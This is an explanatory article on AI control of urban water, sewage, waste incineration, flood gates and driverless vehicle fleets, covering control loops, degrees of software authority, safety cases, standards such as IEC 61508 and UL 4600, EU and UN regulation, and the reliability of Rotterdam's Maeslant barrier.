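# AI control of urban infrastructure: the safety and reliability of automated water, waste and flood systems and robotic vehicle fleets

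## How cities run water, waste and vehicle fleets, and where AI enters

AI control of urban infrastructure is the use of artificial intelligence to operate a city's physical systems: the pumps and gates that move water and keep out floods, the plants that clean sewage and burn rubbish, and the fleets of vehicles that carry people and goods. Automation in these services is old. Sewage pumps have started and stopped automatically at fixed water levels for decades, and few people would call that AI. Newer software uses data to work out how much chlorine to add or which pump to start before a storm, and in some places it sends the command directly to the machine. Whether a city should allow this depends largely on what the software can control and what takes over when it fails.

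### The control loop

Engineers call the computers that run physical machinery operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing. Their basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual description. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a storage tank. The controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the process should hold, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a pump motor or a valve, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. The controller can also be a person who watches a gauge and turns a valve by hand.

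NIST calls a system closed-loop when its output feeds back into its input in this way, open-loop when it follows established settings, and manual when people control it completely. For questions of autonomy, a stricter definition of closed-loop is more useful, in which the machinery carries out the system's commands without a person approving each one. A treatment plant with excellent feedback is not closed-loop in this sense if an operator must press a button before anything moves.

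The controller beside the pump is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores instructions for logic, timing, counting and feedback. A supervisory system oversees it. When equipment is spread across a region, as with sewers and water mains, this system is normally SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from the field sites, displays them in a control room and sends back new set points. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. The slow supervisory loop sets a target, and the fast local loop nested within it holds that target. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

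AI can enter at any of these levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples for each. Some modern PLCs already run small predictive models that detect anomalies or keep a process in a known safe state. At higher levels, models forecast maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators. According to CISA, language models typically belong in the business network, away from the machinery.

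### How a controller arrives at a command

The oldest method is rule-based control, which uses fixed, human-readable conditions written by a person. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in a city in eastern China, a sewer network that carries rain and sewage in the same pipes. Two stations with seven pumps drain it. Each pump starts when the water in the storage tank reaches a set level and stops at a lower one. Such a rule is cheap, fast and easy to check, but it responds late because no pump starts until storm water is already in the tank.

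At every step, model predictive control (MPC) simulates the near future under many candidate plans, picks the best one and carries out only its first action. It then takes new measurements and starts over. Tian and colleagues built an MPC for the same sewer as a comparison. Every ten minutes it ran a hydraulic model half an hour ahead, using the rain forecast, and searched for the pump schedule with the least flooding and overflow. It assumed a measurement at every point in the network, which real sewers do not have, and it needed more than 1,000 seconds to compute each 600-second step. They present it as an idealised benchmark with no limit on the search. An MPC in service would have to search less thoroughly.

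Reinforcement learning does much of the heavy computing in advance. A program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty after each, and over many runs settles on a strategy, which is a function that assigns an action to every state of the system. Training on a real system could flood houses, so it takes place in simulation. A simulation of a particular system that engineers keep up to date with measurements from that system is called a digital twin. Sacile (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, trained two controllers in simulation to manage the air supply of a sewage works. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, used the same method for the 14 sea gates at Hvide Sande on the Danish west coast. Their controller learns afresh for the next three days each time a new weather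 forecast arrives, which happens every six hours. In both projects, a strategy that does well in the simulation may do badly wherever the simulation is wrong.

Language-model agents are the most recent kind of AI to be tried. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An agent is an LLM with tools that let it do things such as fetch a web page or issue a command. Agents are attractive for sewer control because they can use information that level sensors don't provide. In the system of Tian and colleagues, one agent collects the weather service's official warnings, and a second combines them with operators' written experience to produce pump commands. If a command breaks the specifications, a final check restores the old water-level rules, which the real stations still use. Over ten simulated storms, the system cut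 the volume of flooding and overflow by 69 to 91 per cent compared with the rules, while the idealised MPC cut it by 79 to 95 per cent. These reductions are large, but a good part of the gain probably comes from starting the pumps before the rain, which a much simpler program could also do once it had the warning.

### How much authority the software holds

The choice of method doesn't determine how much authority the software has, since the same MPC could print a suggestion or open a sluice. We can distinguish three degrees of authority: the software advises and a person acts; the software chooses set points within bounds that people have fixed, and ordinary controllers do the rest; or the software exercises closed-loop control.

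*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a simulator that advises sewage-plant operators. Given two possible schedules for blowing air into the tanks during the next shift, it estimates how ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and dissolved oxygen would change under each over the following 12 to 36 hours. The operator then chooses between them, so a wrong estimate does harm only if somebody acts on it. That provides some protection, but not much if the operator has no other way to tell that the estimate is wrong.

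Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WaterAdmin*, argue for the middle degree in drinking-water networks because an LLM may issue physically impossible commands and may respond too slowly to work pumps directly. Their agents only turn material such as event schedules and weather reports into targets: expected demand, a pressure range and a tank level. A separate optimiser, trained on a hydraulic simulator, sets the pump speeds and valve positions. Sensible targets can still lead to poor results. In their simulated network, the best version broke the lower pressure limit at a rate of about 15 per cent, against 3 per cent for the simulator's built-in rules. Those rules were a weak baseline, though, because they broke the upper limit 93 per cent of the time.

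Kawasaki's *Labor-Saving Technologies for Municipal Waste Treatment Facilities and Recycling Facilities*, from March 2024, describes an incinerator system with two degrees of AI control. In "guidance mode", the AI's recommended adjustment appears on the operator's screen. In "AI correction mode", the system applies the adjustment to the automatic combustion control. The AI corrects the furnace controls and does not choose a set point, but plant staff can still limit it by setting the range of correction for each control. Kawasaki reports two weeks of stable burning without manual operation, and Mitsubishi reports a longer run of automated operation, though both companies are describing their own systems. Mitsubishi's *Labor Savings Achieved through Application of MaiDAS®* (Hino, Chiba and colleagues, 2026) describes automated operation of four incinerators since October 2024. The system was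 in use for 94 per cent of operating hours, manual operations fell by about 76 per cent, and the plant has run with one operator per shift since January 2025.

K-water, South Korea's public water company, is the leading example of closed-loop control of water. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes an ordinary control loop with a learned model in the middle. Sensors measure the quantity and quality of the water, SCADA collects the readings, the model computes control values, and the system operates equipment such as pumps. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, adds that the calculation repeats every one to five minutes and sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. Shin counts 43 plants in the programme. There is some outside confirmation for the pilot plant at Hwaseong, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day.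 Members of a network of Asian water utilities toured it in October 2024, and their report, A1-HRD (2025), describes human involvement in the AI's chemical dosing as minimal. In the slides, Shin also promises "zero human error", which is true by definition where no human acts but doesn't establish how often the software errs.

Robotaxi fleets hold the same degree of authority, since no person approves each turn of the wheel. Flood defence mostly does not. At Hvide Sande human operators still decide when and how many gates to open, and Kristjansen and colleagues have tested their controller only in simulation. (The storm barrier at Rotterdam, which since 1997 has closed without a human decision, is a famous exception and owes nothing to machine learning.)

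CISA and its partners also distinguish passive AI, which recommends actions, from active AI, which directly influences control. They urge caution about active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise operators to limit its use where no human is in the loop. They say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The guidance is voluntary. K-water's plants and Mitsubishi's furnaces already use active AI, though with specialised models rather than LLMs.

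A few cities have tried to bring many services under one platform. The best known is City Brain, a family of systems from the Chinese company Alibaba. It began in Hangzhou in 2016 with the traffic lights of one district, and the 2018 version covered more than 1,300 lights. Reported gains in traffic flow or speed range from 3 to 15 per cent. By September 2019, Alibaba said 22 Chinese cities and Kuala Lumpur were using City Brain. Hangzhou launched a third version in 2025. Local governments have also used these systems to track pollution and to trace contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of their documented use is traffic management, and they are not evidence that a single AI can run a city's water or waste.

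### Safety, reliability and security

Safety, reliability and security are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system is working. Reliability is the probability that the system works when needed, or for a stated period. Security, in CISA's usage, concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems.

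A sea barrier can be perfectly reliable and still be unsafe. Even if it closes every time the sea rises, rivers keep flowing into the basin behind it, and if it stays closed long enough the land floods from the inside. The model of Hvide Sande allows a rough calculation. Kristjansen and colleagues put the average January inflow from streams at about 5,160 cubic metres a minute, or 7.4 million a day. Spread over a fjord of 290 square kilometres, that inflow would raise the water by about 2.6 centimetres a day. The safe band for the fjord is 25 centimetres deep, so with the gates shut in an average January, the water would rise from the bottom of the band to the top in about ten days. Extreme rain or melting snow, which the model leaves out, would raise it faster.

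The requirements of the Danish coastal authority can even collide with one another. One requires the fjord to stay inside its band. Another requires the gates to stay closed when the water levels on the two sides differ by more than a metre, because the force of the water could damage them permanently. Flow through the gates follows

Q = K · A · √|Δh|,

where A is the area of the opening, Δh the difference in level and K a constant that depends on the direction of flow. The fjord would thus drain fastest when the sea lies far below it, and beyond one metre the rule forbids exactly that. A controller that obeys every gate rule without fail can still leave the fjord too high.

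An intruder who forges the sea-level reading could make a flood barrier close on a calm day. Reliability figures would not capture the harm, because every part would have worked as designed. Security measures add their own risk, since a lock that keeps intruders out of the control screen can also keep out an operator who needs it during a storm.

### What sets infrastructure apart

A mistake can put the wrong dose of a treatment chemical into drinking water, and a pump that fails to start can leave sewage in the street. Such failures affect everyone on the system at once, because households cannot choose their sewer, and they can spread because services depend on one another. NIST describes how an electricity company's loss of a communications network could take a large generator offline and cause a blackout, which could then disrupt water treatment and sewage collection.

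According to Shin, K-water built its models on one to three years of plant data. These include a separate model for heavy rainfall, but a record that short most likely contains no once-in-fifty-years flood or drought, when a city most needs its defences to work.

Operational technology stays in use for a long time, and much of the older equipment lacks the standard data formats and computing power that AI needs. Sacile interviewed fifteen regulators, utility managers and researchers in Italy, France and the Netherlands, and found that infrastructure limits were among the main barriers to adoption, along with fragmented governance and a lack of knowledge about AI. Conditions also change over the equipment's lifetime. Kristjansen and colleagues point out that a gate strategy that works this year may not work in twenty years, because the sea is rising.

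A city also cannot shut down sewage treatment while engineers look for a fault, because sewage keeps arriving. NIST therefore recommends designing systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to manual operation. Manual operation requires people who can still do the work by hand, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills. A plant that has cut its crew to one operator per shift also has fewer people who can take over.

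## The safety case and who demands one

A city that lets software control its pumps or traffic lights needs reason to believe that they will operate safely enough. Engineers often set out that reason in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) gives a typical definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. British law has required offshore oil operators to produce safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

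A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this tank will not spill into the street in a storm of the size it was designed for". The evidence supports the claim and can include test records, calculations or failure data. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Other safety documents can serve as evidence in a safety case, but even together they lack its argument. A certificate records that an organization found a product to meet a standard on a certain date. A test report records what happened in tests, and a risk register lists hazards with a rating and an owner for each. Suppose the file for a pumping station holds a certificate for the level switch, a report on ten simulated storms and a register that rates flooding as "unlikely". Nothing in the file explains why ten storms are enough, or whether the certificate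 covers a switch that hangs in sewage.

### A small safety case for a storm tank

An imaginary storm tank has a floor of 1,000 square metres. Rain and sewage flow in, three pumps each remove 0.5 cubic metres a second, and the tank spills into the street when the water is 5 metres deep. A learned model uses the rain forecast to set the depth at which the pumps start. The PLC that runs the pumps accepts only values between 1 and 3 metres. A float switch at 3.5 metres is wired separately to the pump motors and starts all three, whatever the model and the PLC are doing.

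The top claim has to state the conditions it covers, because no system is safe in all of them. Here the claim is that this tank will not spill into the street in any storm up to the design storm, given the houses and roads that now drain into it and the present version of the model. The design storm sends 2 cubic metres of water a second into the tank for half an hour, after which the inflow drops below what the pumps can remove. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

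| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot keep the pumps off | Wiring diagram of the float switch; a test in which engineers feed the PLC every kind of wrong value | A software update removes the limits, or a repair crew disconnects the switch |
| Once running, the pumps keep the water below 5 metres | Calculation of the design storm; yearly measurement of each pump's output | A pump is away for repair, or more water arrives than the calculation allows |
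| The float switch works when the water reaches it | The maker's failure data; a dated record of a lift test every three months | Grease holds the float down, or staff skip the tests |
| The model cannot wear out the pumps or flood people downstream | A limit on starts per hour, a cut-out at low water and a cap on total discharge, all outside the model | The sewer downstream changes and the cap stays the same |

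The second sub-claim rests on arithmetic. In the worst case, the pumps stay off until the float switch trips at 3.5 metres. Water then enters at 2 cubic metres a second and leaves at 1.5, so the tank gains 0.5 × 1,800 = 900 cubic metres in half an hour. The level rises by 0.9 metres to 4.4, which leaves 60 centimetres to spare. With one pump away for repair, the tank would gain 1,800 cubic metres, but it has room for only 1,500, so it would spill after 25 minutes. A maintenance backlog can therefore make the safety case false even though the software has not changed.

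The model may well start the pumps earlier and prevent small overflows, but the calculation assumes that it chooses badly, and the top claim still holds. This is usually a sensible way to build a case around a learned component, because evidence about that component is the hardest to get.

The inflow is the assumption most likely to be false. An inflow of about 2.33 cubic metres a second, 17 per cent above the design figure, would use up the margin. Engineers estimate the design storm from past rainfall, but the climate is changing and new paving sends more water into the same sewer. The model can also raise the inflow indirectly. If it prevents overflows for several years, the city may conclude that the tank has spare capacity and connect a new housing estate. The street would then depend on the model's skill, which was not part of the safety case.

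### What the standards require, and where learned components strain them

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. A safety function is an action that prevents a particular harm, such as a float switch starting the pumps. The second edition dates from 2010, and a committee has been working on a third for several years. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts at most once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, each level corresponds to a range for the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

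| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The storm tank shows how engineers use such figures. The float switch is needed only when the ordinary controls have failed to start the pumps. Under IEC 61508, engineers may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years, for a control system that was not built as a safety system. If the float switch fails once in 100 demands, the controls and the switch fail together about once in 1,100 years. If the operator's records can't justify a rate lower than one failure a year for the model and its PLC, both fail together about once in 100 years. Both results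 assume the two failures are independent.

These bands describe hardware, which breaks down at random. Software fails when an input triggers a mistake in its specification or code. For software, a SIL therefore refers to a set of methods for specification, design, review and testing, which get stricter at each level. Much of that work is tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it.

A neural network's behaviour lies in thousands or millions of learned numbers, so it has no line of code that starts the pumps in heavy rain. Standard measures of test thoroughness, such as whether the tests have run every statement, also lose their meaning, because a single input to a typical network runs almost all of them. Retraining may change the behaviour everywhere at once, which would invalidate old test results. The experimental gate controller for Hvide Sande learns a new strategy every six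 hours, and since no one could test each strategy by hand, its safety case would need an argument about the learning procedure. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly mentions AI, except to advise against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

Language models add a further difficulty because, as CISA and its partner agencies point out, engineers usually build randomness into them, so the same input can produce different responses. A model that passes a test once could therefore fail the same test when it is repeated.

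*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is the best-known attempt to fill this gap. Its method, AMLAS, has six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case. The team first establishes what the learned component must do for the wider system, then turns that into measurable requirements for performance and for robustness, the ability to cope with disturbed inputs. A model that forecasts the water level in the storm tank might have to come within 20 centimetres of the true level in 99 of 100 test storms, and within 40 when one rain gauge has failed. The team then justifies its data, its training process and its verification results, which must come from data that the developers did not use. Finally, it checks the component inside the real system.

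AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, which makes some weaknesses hard to hide. Plant records as short as K-water's would probably not count as complete. Anyone may use the guidance, and it sets no pass mark. It addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It fits reinforcement learning poorly, and the York researchers published a separate adaptation, AMLAS-RL, in 2025.

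The central standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The third edition, which added trucks, is still the latest. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision or intervention in normal operation. It consists largely of long lists of topics that the safety case must address, from sensor faults to maintenance. It does not prescribe a fixed road test or an acceptable accident rate. A company could follow the standard conscientiously and still overlook a serious hazard, since UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient and says design teams should add to the lists.

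According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), the car industry wanted new standards because two older ones are insufficient for highly automated driving, where learned components behave probabilistically. ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software faults, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that prove inadequate even though nothing has broken. The paper treats UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements to these older standards.

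International standards bodies have moved more slowly on AI in general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, distinguishes three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The storm tank is an example of the second, since a plain float switch guards against the model's errors. The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can handle it, additional methods are needed, or no adequate methods are known.

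TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, will replace it. The British standards body BSI describes the same three situations in its account of the new series, which includes specific details on machine learning. The series was not complete in 2026. Its third part, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, whose comment period closed on 11 April. Until the series is finished, an engineer who wants to put a neural network inside a SIL-rated function has no settled international standard to follow.

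### Who has to make the argument

The clearest legal demand for a safety case concerns vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they must have an audited safety management system, prove that their simulators and other test tools are credible, fit a data recorder in each vehicle, and report continuously after the vehicles go into service.

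Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that follows vehicle regulation. This approach makes sense because vehicles meet more combinations of road and weather than a fixed set of tests can cover, and a manufacturer could tune its software to pass those tests. But it also makes the rules depend heavily on the skill of the officials who review the safety case.

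UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, while the British government, writing a week before the vote, expected early 2027. The forum was considering two texts under different treaties, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The British date is more plausible for the UN Regulation, because countries have at least six months to object to such a text before it enters into force.

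Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test" by being able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act does not spell out a safety case. According to UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the structured case of claims, arguments and evidence comes from the UN Regulation, against which officials will check each vehicle type. Authorisation under the Act is a further step, and the government has yet to consult on its details. It plans the remaining legislation for the second half of 2027, according to UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

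The Act sets the level of the top claim by requiring authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it, several of them because they wanted a more ambitious one. The government has drafted ten safety principles, by the count in CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and they mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, fleets of them will be as safe as careful drivers. This inference is a weak point in the argument. Examiners can rely on it with people because human skills tend to come together, but a vehicle may handle a hundred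 junctions perfectly and then make an error that no person would make. The government accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks. The Act also requires ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year, which should reveal some of these errors, though only after the vehicles are on the road.

In Europe, the AI Act (European Union, 2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not mention sewage, waste or flood defence. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and the provider must keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. This documentation resembles a safety case, but its top claim is that the system meets the Act's requirements, not that a particular waterworks is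 safe with the software in it. For infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the documentation.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the European Union's definition of a safety component. It now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, as well as those whose failure endangers people or property. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

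The maker of a model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks may sell it as a way to save chemicals, but a bad dose can make people ill, so under the new text the model should count as a safety component. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage of the original Act, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A waterworks needs its dosing controller, so on that reading the controller could be exempt from duties that apply to an alarm beside it. A recital cannot override an article, so the wider reading ought to prevail.

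The published examples don't settle the matter. They date back to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), issued in May, before the new definition became law. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts as high-risk an AI pressure sensor for drinking water, a system that adjusts traffic lights, and one that predicts sewage overflows where these affect drinking water. It excludes predictive maintenance and traffic analysis that does not itself trigger any change. Its reasons are hard to reconcile. It excludes traffic analysis partly because traffic systems can function without it, but includes a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges, even though the Commission says the bridge can be managed without the detector. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category "a narrow gateway". The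 storm-tank model would qualify only if an overflow could reach the drinking water.

The duties for these infrastructure uses begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged. A private water company could therefore keep installing an unchanged 2027 model well into the 2030s with no new duties. The reach of the exemption will depend heavily on whether retraining a system on new plant data counts as a design change. Machinery, which would include many waste-sorting robots, now has its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent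 AI requirements to it by August 2028.

Operators of sewage works and flood gates mostly have to rely on voluntary guidance. Much of the advice from CISA and its partners would supply evidence for a safety case, though they do not ask for one by name. They advise operators to test AI away from the live plant first, and later with real hardware connected. Operators should also find out in which states the AI fails, its ratio of false to true alarms, and how to bypass it. The advice also includes setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control and adding the new ways of failing to existing safety procedures.

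The agencies advise keeping language models out of safety decisions because a model can produce a plausible but false answer, and an operator who acts on it may create a danger. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. They hold that people remain responsible for safety.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

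A safety case can look thorough and still miss a fatal hazard. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people aboard died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE handed over its analysis, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still open.

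Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the criticism more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. This tendency, known as confirmation bias, affects even honest and competent people. Leveson proposed that analysts instead try to find out how the system could become dangerous. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

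The criticism that safety cases are biased applies with some force to AI in cities. The supplier of a pump controller usually writes the safety case, wants the contract and knows the model's good results best. The Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, but penalties for dishonesty do not solve the problem when biased authors believe what they write.

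Defenders of the safety case usually answer critics first by pointing to independent review. IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be more independent of the designer as the stakes rise, up to a separate organisation at SIL 4, and UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. But independent review failed on the Nimrod, where Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported BAE's work without reading the reports. An assessor needs the time to read, the knowledge to object and the power to delay the project, and self-assessment under the AI Act guarantees none of these.

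Another answer is to write the doubts into the case. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, the people writing the case record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and must either remove each one or explain why they accept it. The right-hand column of the storm-tank table is a crude list of defeaters. Reviewers can challenge a written doubt more easily than they can notice a missing one, and a case that lists none is suspect. But the same people usually write the claims and the doubts, and neither will include a hazard that nobody has imagined.

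The most convincing answer is to check the safety case against what happens in operation. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, describes as measurements tied to particular claims, each with a threshold. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false, whether or not anyone has been hurt. For the storm tank, useful indicators would be an inflow above 2 cubic metres a second, a day with fewer than three working pumps, and a failed or missed test of the float switch. The operator can count all of these without waiting for floods, which are too rare to provide much evidence in time. The monitoring duties in the UN rules will give vehicle regulators data of this kind. Nobody has to collect it in a sewage works, and somebody must still have the authority to act when the inflow reaches 2.1 cubic metres a second, even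 if nothing has flooded.

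## Reliability on demand: the Rotterdam barrier that closes itself

A float switch in a storm tank may hang idle for years before the water reaches it, so a fault can stay hidden until a test or an emergency reveals it. When a pump that runs all day breaks down, somebody usually notices. Engineers therefore rate the switch by its probability of failure on demand and the pump by its failures per hour.

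A simple formula connects the two measures. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate λ, and staff test the device and repair any fault at intervals of length T. A fault then lasts half an interval on average before a test reveals it, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ · T / 2.

How reliably a valve works on demand depends as much on how often the maintenance crew tests it as on the valve itself. A valve that sticks once in 50 years on average will fail on about 1 demand in 100 if the crew tests it once a year, and on about 1 in 1,200 if they test it monthly.

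The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam and Dordrecht from the North Sea. It stands open so that ships can reach the port, and it has to close when a storm drives the sea too high. Its two hollow gates are each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it. To close the barrier, the control system floods the docks where the gates rest so that the gates float. Machines then push them into the waterway, where they fill with water and sink to the bottom.

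### How many closures would settle the matter

If the barrier fails on a fraction p of demands, and the demands are independent, it will get through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true figure is no worse than p, that probability must be 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The barrier closes when the forecast water level at Rotterdam exceeds 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a doctoral thesis funded by Rijkswaterstaat, puts the yearly frequency of a sea level above h metres at 10^(−(h − 2.1)/0.75). For 3 metres this gives 0.063, or about once in 16 years.

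| Figure to show | Failure-free demands | Years, at one closure a year | Years, counting storms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29 | 460 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 299 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 47,000 |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from about 3,000 demands to about 4,700. The calculation also assumes that the barrier stays the same, but Rijkswaterstaat keeps repairing and changing it.

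More frequent tests would help, but they are expensive. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues report in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* that the barrier has one test closure a year, just before the storm season. WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil* announced a test that would stop shipping from 12.50 on a Saturday until 04.25 on the Sunday. Closing Europe's largest port 300 times to check the barrier's failure rate is not practical. By the end of 2023 the barrier had closed in three storms, and with one test a year it had made roughly thirty closures. Even if all of them succeeded, they would be barely enough to show that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10. A planned test also reveals little about how the equipment copes with a storm.

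### Two estimates a hundredfold apart

Engineers cannot get the figure from closures, so they calculate it from the failure probabilities of the barrier's parts. Their main tool is the fault tree, which came to flood defence from nuclear power. It starts with the unwanted event, in this case a barrier that stays open in a storm, and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event above it, so small probabilities roughly add up. At an AND gate, all the failures have to happen together, so their probabilities multiply, provided they have no common cause.

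Suppose a dock fails to flood on 1 demand in 1,000, and either of two pumps can sink a gate. If each pump fails on 1 demand in 50, both fail on 1 in 2,500. The top event then has a probability of 1/1,000 + 1/2,500, or about 1 in 700. For the real barrier, Mooyaart describes more than 1,200 pages of fault trees, a database file of over 7,000 lines, and many inconsistencies between the model and the accompanying report.

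The arguments for the reliability of older barriers were simpler. The Hollandsche IJssel barrier, east of Rotterdam, dates from 1958. Its designers planned two gates, one behind the other, which could drop under their own weight without outside power. If one stuck, the other would close the river. But the second gate was not in place until 1976, so for eighteen years the barrier lacked the spare that this argument depended on.

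The Maeslant barrier, completed in 1997, was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The contractor concluded that people would make too many mistakes to meet this requirement, so it fully automated the closing procedure. Shortly after delivery, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat argued that the barrier did not meet the requirement. The agency decided in 2000 to redo the analysis, and in 2003 the nuclear consultancy NRG estimated the probability of failure at about 1 in 10.

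Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the gap. The designers made one estimate for all the software together, while NRG made an estimate for each software task. Even NRG's lowest failure probability for a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all the software. Under an OR gate, any one failed task makes the closure fail, so the probabilities add up quickly. If a closure needed a hundred tasks and each failed once in 10,000 times, the software alone would fail on about 1 closure in 100.

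The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. Its absence changed many of the failure probabilities. For example, under the formula for hidden faults, a part that staff test every two years instead of every month is 24 times as likely to fail when they need it.

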